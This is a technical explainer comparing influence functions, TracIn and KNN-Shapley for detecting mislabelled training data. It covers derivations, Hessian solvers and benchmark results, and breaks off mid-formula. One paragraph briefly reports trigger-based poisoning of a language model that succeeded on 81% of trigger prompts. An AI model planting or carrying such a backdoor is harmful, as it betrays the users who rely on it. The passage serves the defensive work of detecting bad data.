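# Finding low-quality training data with influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley: accuracy and computing cost

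## What the scores estimate and how tests for bad data work

Data valuation methods score each training example by how much it helps or harms the model. Engineers use the scores to decide which examples to inspect, relabel or remove, because few teams can check a large dataset by hand. Three well-known families of methods calculate this score differently. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if it had trained without an example. They come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern models. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up an example's effect along the training run. KNN-Shapley averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the data, using a nearest-neighbour classifier in place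 of the real model. This classifier labels an input based on the labels of the most similar training examples.

A training point is one example in the training set, usually an input with its label, such as a photograph labeled "frog". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. The gradient of a loss is the list of rates at which it changes as each parameter changes. Researchers keep a validation set of trusted examples that they don't use for training. Performance, written U below, is any score on that set for which higher is better, such as accuracy or the negative of the loss.

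For example, suppose the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has one parameter, a single number that it predicts every time. The loss on a value is half the squared error. The prediction with the lowest average training loss is the mean, 4. If the validation set contains only the value 2, the validation loss is (4 − 2)²/2 = 2. Its gradient at 4 is also 2, so raising the prediction by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss.

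### Leaving one point out, or averaging over subsets

The oldest definition of a point's value compares two models, one with the point and one without it. If D is the full training set and U(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S, the leave-one-out value of point i is

$$v_{\text{loo}}(i) = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This measures how much performance the model loses when the point is removed and all the others are kept. If performance is the negative of the validation loss, the value equals the rise in validation loss after removal. Removing the 1 raises the mean of the remaining numbers to 5 and the validation loss to 4.5, a change of +2.5. Removing the 2 changes the loss by +1.56, and removing the 3 changes it by +0.72. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2 and the loss to zero, a change of −2, so the 10 is the only harmful point.

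In this report, a positive data value means that a training point helps the model and a negative value means that it harms the model, so the points with the lowest values are the candidates for removal. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the same signs. Koh and Liang's basic quantity has the opposite sign because it measures how the loss changes when a point gets slightly more weight, so harmful points have positive values.

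Computing exact leave-one-out values requires retraining the model once per point, which is infeasible for large models. Training is also random, so two runs on identical data can give different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one point's value with a standard deviation of σ therefore takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models.

Even exact leave-one-out values can mislead when the dataset contains duplicates. Suppose one example adds a full unit of performance, and the dataset contains it twice. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out value of zero. Garima and colleagues make this objection to methods that mimic removal. It applies equally to bad data, since two copies of the same damaging example can each look harmless.

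The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by asking about many training sets instead of one. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, write it for n training points as

$$v_{\text{shap}}(i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \bigl( U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \bigr)$$

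Suppose we pick a subset size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random subset of that size from the other points. The Shapley value of point i is the average improvement in performance from adding i to that subset. In the example with two copies, each copy gets half a unit because each is equally likely to be added first.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three fairness conditions: a point that never changes performance should get zero, two points that always contribute equally should get the same value, and when performance is the sum of separate scores, a point's value should be the sum of its values for each score. Leave-one-out also meets these conditions as written, although Ghorbani and Zou say it doesn't. Unlike Shapley values, however, leave-one-out values generally don't add up to the whole gain in performance over having no data, a property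 called efficiency.

If a model with no data predicts 0, the Shapley values of the four numbers are 4.19, 3.70, 2.93 and −10.81. The order is the same as before, but the 10 scores much worse because the Shapley value also counts its effect in small subsets, where fewer other points dilute it. Adding the 10 to a training set that contains only the 3 moves the prediction from 3 to 6.5 and raises the validation loss from 0.5 to 10.1. Leave-one-out suits deleting a single point from a fixed dataset, while the Shapley value makes more sense when, as Wu and colleagues put it, the other data that will be used with the point is still uncertain.

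Ghorbani and Zou stress that a point's value also depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. In the toy case, changing the validation value from 2 to 9 makes 10 the only helpful training point, with a leave-one-out value of +12.

The choice of performance measure matters even more for methods that use gradients. Accuracy changes in jumps, so these methods need a smooth substitute, called a behaviour surrogate. This can be the loss or a logit (the raw score a model gives a class before turning scores into probabilities). In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared surrogates on a small image classifier for which they could compute the effects accurately. Switching from loss to logit changed the ranking of training points significantly, so two methods can disagree because they use different surrogates, even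 if neither has made an error.

### Validation influence and self-influence

Studies also differ in which loss they measure, and comparisons between methods often obscure this. Validation influence is a training point's estimated effect on the validation loss, and self-influence is its estimated effect on its own loss. The table gives both for the toy case, calculated by exact removal instead of estimated.

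| Training value | Validation influence (leave-one-out) | Shapley value | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.50 | +4.19 | +3.50 |
| 2 | +1.56 | +3.70 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.72 | +2.93 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −10.81 | +14.00 |

With self-influence, high scores are suspicious rather than low ones. If the model predicts a point badly when trained without it, nothing else in the data supports that point, and a wrong label is one likely reason. Both scores mark the 10 as suspicious, but the second most suspicious point by self-influence is the 1, which is the most helpful point on the validation set.

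Koh and Liang used self-influence in their test on spam email because they assumed no access to test data, and Garima and colleagues followed the same approach. Self-influence is attractive because it needs no trusted labels, but it does need errors to be rare and unsystematic, according to a footnote in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). If a labelling team marks every wolf as a dog, each wolf example helps the model fit the same wrong label on the others, so none of them stands out.

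*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) objects that when a gradient method compares a point with itself, the score depends only on the size of the point's gradient, not its direction. Ranking points by this score will miss a mislabelled point that has a small gradient, even if it pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Recent studies still use different scores. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) ranks points by self-influence, while *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) uses influence on a clean validation set, where mislabelled points should score low. Their results are therefore not directly comparable. Validation influence is closer to what a data cleaner wants to know, but it only detects harm that shows up on the validation examples.

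### Kinds of low-quality data

"Bad data" covers several problems, and a method that catches one may miss another. The most studied problem is wrong labels, but *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) points out that even these are hard to define. If inputs of a certain kind truly belong to one class 99% of the time and to another 1% of the time, it is unclear whether an example with the rarer label is a mistake. The paper counts a label as wrong if its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold, though that probability is unknown in practice.

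In other cases the label is right but the input is damaged, by a faulty sensor or by a placeholder such as −9999 for a missing measurement. Duplicates can distort the scores even when they are accurate. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark for data valuation, that people who sell data might copy or alter it to raise their payment, and that most valuation methods have no defence against this.

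Poisoned examples are ones an attacker plants to make the model misbehave, often only when a particular trigger appears. When Li and colleagues poisoned a language model this way, the attack worked on 81% of the prompts designed to trigger it, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed near 94%. Such harm would barely show up on an ordinary validation set, so the validation examples have to include the bad behaviour.

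Correct but rare examples are the hardest for a data cleaner to handle. George and colleagues note that they can provide the last few percent of a classifier's accuracy and most of the information about small groups of people. A model can't easily distinguish them from errors because few other examples support them.

Correct points can also do harm, so a low score is a reason to inspect a point but only sometimes a reason to delete it. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately removing most of the children who had not returned. That left four children among roughly 20,000 patients, and three of the four had been readmitted. When the model got another child's outcome wrong, those three accurate records scored as strongly harmful to that prediction. The problem was that the data included too few children who had not returned,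 and deleting the three records would hide that problem without fixing it.

### The planted-error test

Nobody has a full list of the errors in a real dataset, so researchers usually add errors themselves. They take a dataset they believe to be clean, change some of the labels and train a model on the result. They then score every point without using the record of which labels they changed, and check how near the altered points fall to the suspicious end of the ranking.

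Studies differ in how much data they corrupt and how they corrupt it. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails. Garima and colleagues also changed 10% of labels, but they first trained a model on the correct data and then gave each chosen image the wrong label that the model scored highest. Jiang and colleagues changed the labels of between 5% and 20% of 1,000 training points, and in a separate test added random noise to the inputs instead. Li and colleagues trained on 45,000 images with 5% to 40% of the labels wrong, and kept another 5,000 clean images as the trusted set.

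Suppose that 100 of 1,000 points are mislabelled, and an inspector checks the 100 most suspicious points and finds 60 errors. Recall, the share of errors found, is 60%. Precision at k is the fraction of errors among the top k points or the top k percent, so precision at 10% is also 60%. The two are equal here only because the inspector checked as many points as there were errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also checks as many points as there are errors for its main results, and reports the share of errors missed, which would be 40% in this example.

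AUROC and AUPRC summarise the whole ranking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad point ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random ranking gives 0.5. AUPRC averages precision as more of the bad points are found, and random ranking gives roughly the share of bad points, which is 0.1 here.

A method can have a high AUROC and still be of little use to someone inspecting the data. Suppose a ranking of 1,000 points starts with 90 good ones, followed by all 100 bad ones. Its AUROC is 0.90, but the first 90 inspections find no bad data, and its AUPRC is only about 0.33. A ranking with a low AUROC can also be useful. Li and colleagues report one with an AUROC of 0.50 in which 81% of the top 1% were mislabelled. For someone with time to check a few hundred examples, precision near the top matters most.

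F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and computing it requires classifying each point as good or bad. Jiang and colleagues do this by splitting the scores into two clusters and flagging the cluster with the lower average. F1 therefore depends on how the scores are split as well as how they rank the points. The F1 of random guessing also varies with the share of points that are bad and the share flagged. For example, flagging half the points at random when 20% are bad gives about 0.29.

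### Artificial errors and real ones

Planting errors lets researchers vary the error rate and count how many errors a method finds and misses. But the most common kind, the symmetric flip, is unrealistic because it makes every wrong label equally likely whatever the input. Real mistakes depend on the example, so people confuse a blurry cat with a dog far more often than with a truck.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) uses symmetric flips and two more realistic kinds of artificial noise, asymmetric and confidence-based. Only confidence-based noise depends on the individual image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) uses real human mistakes instead. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The resulting sets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N,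 pair the workers' labels with the reference labels.

Systematic labelling errors are harder to detect than random ones. With the same images and type of network, the best method that Pickler and colleagues tried missed about 6% of the errors when half the labels were random flips, and the best method missed 13% when people had mislabelled 40% of the images. On two web-collected sets, of clothing and food, the best methods missed 28% and 33%. These detectors use a model's predictions during training, unlike influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley, but those methods probably have the same weakness, since systematic errors remove the contrast that any method relies on.

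Studies of text data find that human labelling errors follow patterns, but they differ on how much these errors harm models. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that models learn the patterns. As human label noise increased, accuracy appeared to rise when measured against equally noisy test labels, while true accuracy fell. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found that a model generalised better under real noise than under the same amount of synthetic noise.

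A good score on randomly flipped labels therefore shows that a method can find isolated labels that clash with their surroundings, but it is little evidence that the method can find shared misconceptions or poison. These tests also count some correct detections as false alarms, because the supposedly clean benchmarks contain errors of their own. Pickler and colleagues list CIFAR and ImageNet among the datasets with known labelling mistakes.

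## Influence functions: estimating removal without retraining

Computing exact leave-one-out values requires retraining the model once for each training point, but influence functions estimate all of them from a single trained model. Koh and Liang give one training point slightly more weight in the training loss and use calculus to find how fast the trained parameters change in response. They then multiply that rate by the change in weight from deleting the point to estimate the effect of deletion.

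### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a point z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training points. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. Now add a small extra weight ε to point i and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i, \theta)$$

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training. The point already has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n cancels it and gives the model trained without the point. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

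$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which converts a small move in the parameters into the resulting change in the gradient. The extra weight on point i creates a new gradient, and the parameters have to move until the change in R's gradient cancels it. Removal is a step of −1/n, so it shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives the estimated data value:

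$$v_{\text{inf}}(i) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

The influence score estimates how much validation loss would rise if a training point were removed, so low scores indicate harmful points, as with leave-one-out values. Replacing the validation gradient with the training point's own gradient gives self-influence.

In the toy case, where the model predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the prediction by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2. The validation gradient is 2, so the predicted change in validation loss is 2 × −1.5 = −3, compared with a true change of −2. For removing the 1, 2 and 3, the predicted changes in validation loss are +1.5, +1 and +0.5. All four estimates are wrong in size, but their signs and ranking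 are correct.

The formula makes two errors with opposite effects. The predicted shift is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four points, although only three remain after deletion. Using three quarters of the Hessian would give a shift of exactly −2. The predicted change in loss is too large because the formula treats the validation loss as a straight line, while the curve flattens as the prediction approaches 2. The formula therefore implies a validation loss of −1 after removal, which is impossible for a squared error. Both errors become small when the removed point is a tiny part of the dataset.

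The inverse Hessian matters for finding bad data because it accounts for the other training points. If few of them constrain the parameters in some direction, a single point can move the parameters a long way in that direction. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help on a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt. Many of the harmful images were 7s once the inverse Hessian was included.

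The validation gradient is the same for every training point, so a program can compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹∇L_val once and then score each point by taking its dot product with that point's gradient. Self-influence requires a separate inverse-Hessian-vector product for each point, because the point's own gradient replaces the validation gradient.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation needs the trained parameters to be at a minimum of the loss, since it starts from a gradient of zero. It also needs the loss to be smooth and to curve upwards in every direction around that minimum. Otherwise the Hessian may have no inverse, or the estimated change may move the parameters towards a higher loss. The derivation also treats removing a whole point as a small change. Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex everywhere, which gives it a single minimum. Logistic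 regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) still describes the need for full convergence as unrealistic and the need to invert large matrices as impractical.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the two matched closely for the 500 most influential points. The next test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. With a correction for this, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the retraining results for the 100 most influential points.

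A third check used a support vector machine, which violates the smoothness assumption. Its hinge loss consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't depend on how close a point is to the corner. The estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation rose to 0.95.

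### Ways to handle the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, it has more than 600 trillion entries. Nobody can invert a matrix that large directly, so every practical method makes some compromise.

The simplest approach is to treat all the layers except the last as fixed. The last layer of a classifier is then a logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers, and its Hessian is often small enough to invert explicitly. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on MNIST had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. They also froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to study how it distinguishes dogs from fish. Freezing the earlier layers restores the convexity that the theory requires, but it ignores any damage that a bad point did to the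 features.

Other methods keep all the parameters and never build the matrix. They exploit the fact that multiplying one example's Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing its gradient. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations, searches for the vector t that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2} t^\top H t - v^\top t$$

The gradient of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero exactly when t = H⁻¹v. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the entire training set, and using random batches instead works poorly because the algorithm is sensitive to noise.

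LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, is built for random batches. It relies on a series that works for matrices as it does for numbers:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

If H is the number 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which approaches 2, the correct inverse. The program starts with the vector v and repeatedly replaces the estimate u with v + (I − H)u, using a Hessian computed on one random example or a small batch. The series converges only if the curvature is below a certain limit, so users first have to scale the loss down. On MNIST logistic regression, Koh and Liang found that 5,000 steps, averaged over 10 repeats, gave accurate results. Even one repeat identified the most influential points.

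Stopping the series early causes the largest errors where the curvature is low. If H is 0.01, the correct inverse is 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only about 63. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) showed how to choose LiSSA's settings based on the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, limits the step size. The ratio of the total curvature to that eigenvalue sets a minimum batch size, below which LiSSA may not converge. They estimated both quantities with random measurements of the matrix. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they recommended batches of at least 100 images and at least 150 steps.

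That low number of steps depends on a strong correction to the Hessian, a damping value of 5. Under Klochkov and Liu's rule, less damping requires more steps, and ResNet-18 would need more than 50,000 at the value of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used on their small network.

Randomised sketching multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions of numbers to a few hundred or thousand. Dot products between the compressed gradients stay close to the original ones with high probability, and any matrix to invert is now small. Tailor and colleagues use such sketches to compute their own attribution score, which is based on how much uncertainty a set of points removes. TRAK, a method related to influence functions, also projects gradients randomly. Sketching adds random error to every score, while methods that keep only the directions of highest curvature can lose information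 needed to compute the scores.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is much easier to invert. It was designed to speed up training. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) separates K-FAC into three approximations.

The method first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so it is safer to invert. The dropped term is negligible if the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, because each example's contribution is multiplied by its output error. Mislabelled points that the model has not fitted have large output errors, so the approximation may be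 least accurate on the datasets that need cleaning.

K-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, so a program can invert each layer's matrix separately. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of the signal entering through that weight and the gradient at the unit it leads to. K-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, so it can store one small matrix for the incoming signals and another for the gradients at the units. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only two million entries in total.

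Independence is a strong assumption, since the inputs that activate a layer strongly may also be the ones that the model gets wrong. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, including any errors in them, but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. Hong and colleagues tested each approximation on small networks trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and more accurate curvature consistently gave more accurate influence scores. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects, caused most of the error. The experiment is far smaller than any practical use, so it's unclear whether the same error dominates in large models.

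EK-FAC requires much less computation than thousands of LiSSA steps, but additional computation does not reduce its error as it does LiSSA's. For convolutional layers, which are common in image models, EK-FAC requires two further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image, and it performs noticeably worse on these layers.

### What damping does

Most of these methods add a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue before inverting, a step called damping. Damping makes the inverse exist when some curvatures are zero and keeps the result stable when they are close to zero. Along a direction with curvature σ, the method multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. With λ at 0.01, the factor barely changes for a direction with curvature 1, but it falls from 10,000 to about 99 for one with curvature 0.0001.

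Damping therefore suppresses the directions in which single points can move the model furthest. Very heavy damping makes all directions count about equally, so the ranking becomes the same as with a plain dot product between gradients. According to Klochkov and Liu, when damping is moderate, the inverse Hessian nearly removes the steepest directions, which many training points share, and keeps the rarer ones. When they compared sentences using a language model, plain gradient similarity generally rated unrelated sentences as more alike than influence did.

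Stopping LiSSA early has almost the same effect as increasing the damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J steps of size α acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). For example, stopping after 100 steps of size 0.1 is roughly equivalent to adding 0.1 to λ.

### Where the estimates fail in deep networks

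*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares influence estimates with the results of retraining on progressively larger networks. It mostly reports the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The first networks classified flowers from a few measurements and were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so the solver could not have caused any failure.

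Even there, the results depended heavily on how they built and trained the network. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates also became less accurate as they added layers, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose. Basu and colleagues suggest that stronger curvature makes the straight-line approximation worse. Switching from the exact Hessian to LiSSA made only a marginal difference.

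On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for ResNet-50. Several deep networks did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. ResNet-18 scored 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay but 0.42 with it, so weight decay does not reliably improve the correlation. Results also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for one small network on MNIST. Averaging over a validation set should reduce some of this variation.

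Most of these tests ranked only the most influential training points. When Basu and colleagues took points from the 30th percentile of influence scores, the correlation dropped significantly. This drop matters less for data cleaning, because these points have low and similar scores, and cleaning mainly requires the extreme end of the ranking to be right.

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million could hardly change the loss that much, so the comparison measured mostly noise.

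*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines these experiments and, according to Hong and colleagues, attributes part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluation.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, go further and argue that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and a retrained model into five parts:

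1. The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe a move away from the trained parameters, while retraining normally starts from scratch and can end at a different minimum.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap arises because engineers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without the point then changes the model in ways that have nothing to do with the point.
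4. Linearisation error comes from extending a rate of change in a straight line.
5. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts by how much it changed the network's outputs, on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. For logistic regression, all five were small. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. They conclude that the first three come from answering a different question and that only the last two are errors.

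They call the answer to that different question the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of point i, it is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta, \hat\theta) - \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set. For common losses, it is equivalent to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on point i, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Together, they describe a model that unlearns one point while otherwise changing as little as possible. In the toy case with no damping, the minimum is at 2, the same as after retraining, because that model has converged and its loss has only one minimum.

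The two targets differ sharply in deep networks. The table shows the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three targets on a tenth of MNIST. Each correlation is for the change in test loss after removing a random training point.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
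| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 points per experiment, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. Contrary to Basu and colleagues, they found no strong link between depth and the sources of error. They also found a substantial difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained model, two methods that Basu and colleagues had treated as nearly interchangeable.

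Klochkov and Liu later compared LiSSA with the same target on ImageNet, using 25 training images and two ResNets. LiSSA's estimates agreed closely with the target for some images, and both were close to zero for others. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, possibly because those images changed the model too much for a linear estimate to be accurate.

This argument supports the accuracy of influence functions more than their usefulness for cleaning data. Someone who deletes a training point normally retrains from scratch and wants to know how the new model will perform. Bae and colleagues reply that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require predicting the result of retraining exactly. This is plausible, since a wrong label should stand out under either definition of influence, but it means that tests on planted errors are better evidence of usefulness for cleaning than a correlation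 with either definition.

People cleaning data also tend to delete many points at once. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores. Tailor and colleagues note that this ignores interactions between points and can over-count near-duplicates. In the toy case, deleting both the 3 and the 10 changes the prediction by −2.5, but the summed estimates give only −1.25. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as the share of removed data grows. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking points than for predicting how much a large clean-up will help.

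### Gains from better solvers

Bae and colleagues found solver error to be a minor problem, but Wang and colleagues show that reducing it can improve the scores considerably. Their algorithm, ASTRA, combines LiSSA's repeated updates with EK-FAC. Plain LiSSA is slow because it must use the same step size in steep and shallow directions. ASTRA multiplies each update by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, which evens out the curvature and makes the shallow directions converge much faster. With suitable settings, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can need thousands.

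Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predict real retraining, but they removed large groups instead of single points. They drew 100 random halves of each training set and retrained on each half several times to average out the randomness of training. They then calculated the rank correlation between the actual results and the sums of the influence scores. For CIFAR-10, this required training 5,000 models.

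ASTRA reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from several trained models. It beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Some of that gain may come from the averaging, although they found that averaging helps more when the solver is accurate.

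These results also make the near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch less discouraging. Deleting one random point has a tiny effect that the randomness of training easily hides. Removing half the data and averaging over several runs makes the effect visible, and influence functions then predict it moderately well, even though the networks violate the assumptions of the derivation. Solver error probably looked unimportant to Bae and colleagues because differences between training runs were large enough to hide it.

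In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues traced the improvement to low-curvature directions. When they restricted the influence calculation to high-curvature directions, the correlation fell substantially. LiSSA solves for the high-curvature directions first, so stopping it early discards much of the useful information. This may be why some public comparisons rank LiSSA-based influence functions below plain gradient dot products, a result that reflects the solver's settings as much as the method.

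ASTRA still has to compare its result with the gradient of every training point, and a better solver can't fix the other sources of error. On FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the scores improved greatly only after averaging over several models, which suggests that random variation between training runs was the main obstacle there. A high correlation on random halves of a dataset also doesn't guarantee that the worst individual points rank last.

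Some methods don't assume that training has converged and instead differentiate through the training run itself, which is called unrolled differentiation. One such method, SOURCE, makes this computationally feasible by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. Every segment needs its own inverse-Hessian-vector product, and ASTRA improved SOURCE's scores in most settings too.

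## TracIn: adding up gradient agreement during training

TracIn tracks how the validation loss changes during training. Each parameter update changes the loss slightly, and Garima and colleagues credit that change to the training points used in the update. TracIn therefore doesn't need to assume that training has converged, unlike influence functions, which start from a finished model.

### From single updates to saved checkpoints

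Suppose that training uses one point at a time, and that step t uses the point z_t to move the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. The ideal influence of point i is the total fall in validation loss over all the steps that used it:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(i) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z_i} \bigl( L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \bigr)$$

A positive score means that the point helped. Every step belongs to exactly one point, so the scores of all n points add up to the total fall in validation loss over a run of T steps:

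$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(i) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$$

In the toy case, training starts from a prediction of 0 and uses the points 1, 2, 3 and 10 once each, in that order, with a step size of 0.1. The four updates lower the loss on the validation value 2 by 0.20, 0.34, 0.43 and 0.91, a total of 1.88, so the loss falls from 2 to 0.12.

Computing the ideal score requires choosing the validation points before training and measuring their loss after every update. Garima and colleagues avoid this with a first-order approximation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, moves the parameters by −η_t times the gradient of the training loss, where η_t is the step size or learning rate. If the step is small, the validation loss changes almost in a straight line, so

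$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_t, \theta_t)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients agree, meaning a step that lowers the training point's loss also lowers the validation loss. For the first update in the toy case, the approximation gives 0.20, which is almost exact. For the 10, it gives 1.36 instead of 0.91, because the 10 causes a much larger step and the loss curve flattens along the way.

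Real training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of points, called a minibatch, and makes one update for all of them. The ideal definition offers no obvious way to divide the resulting change in loss among the members of the batch. The approximation does, because a dot product with an average is the average of the separate dot products. If B_t is the batch used at step t and b is its size, each point's score is

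$$\text{TracIn}(i) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

This formula still needs the parameters at every step, which would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only k checkpoints that engineers saved during training:

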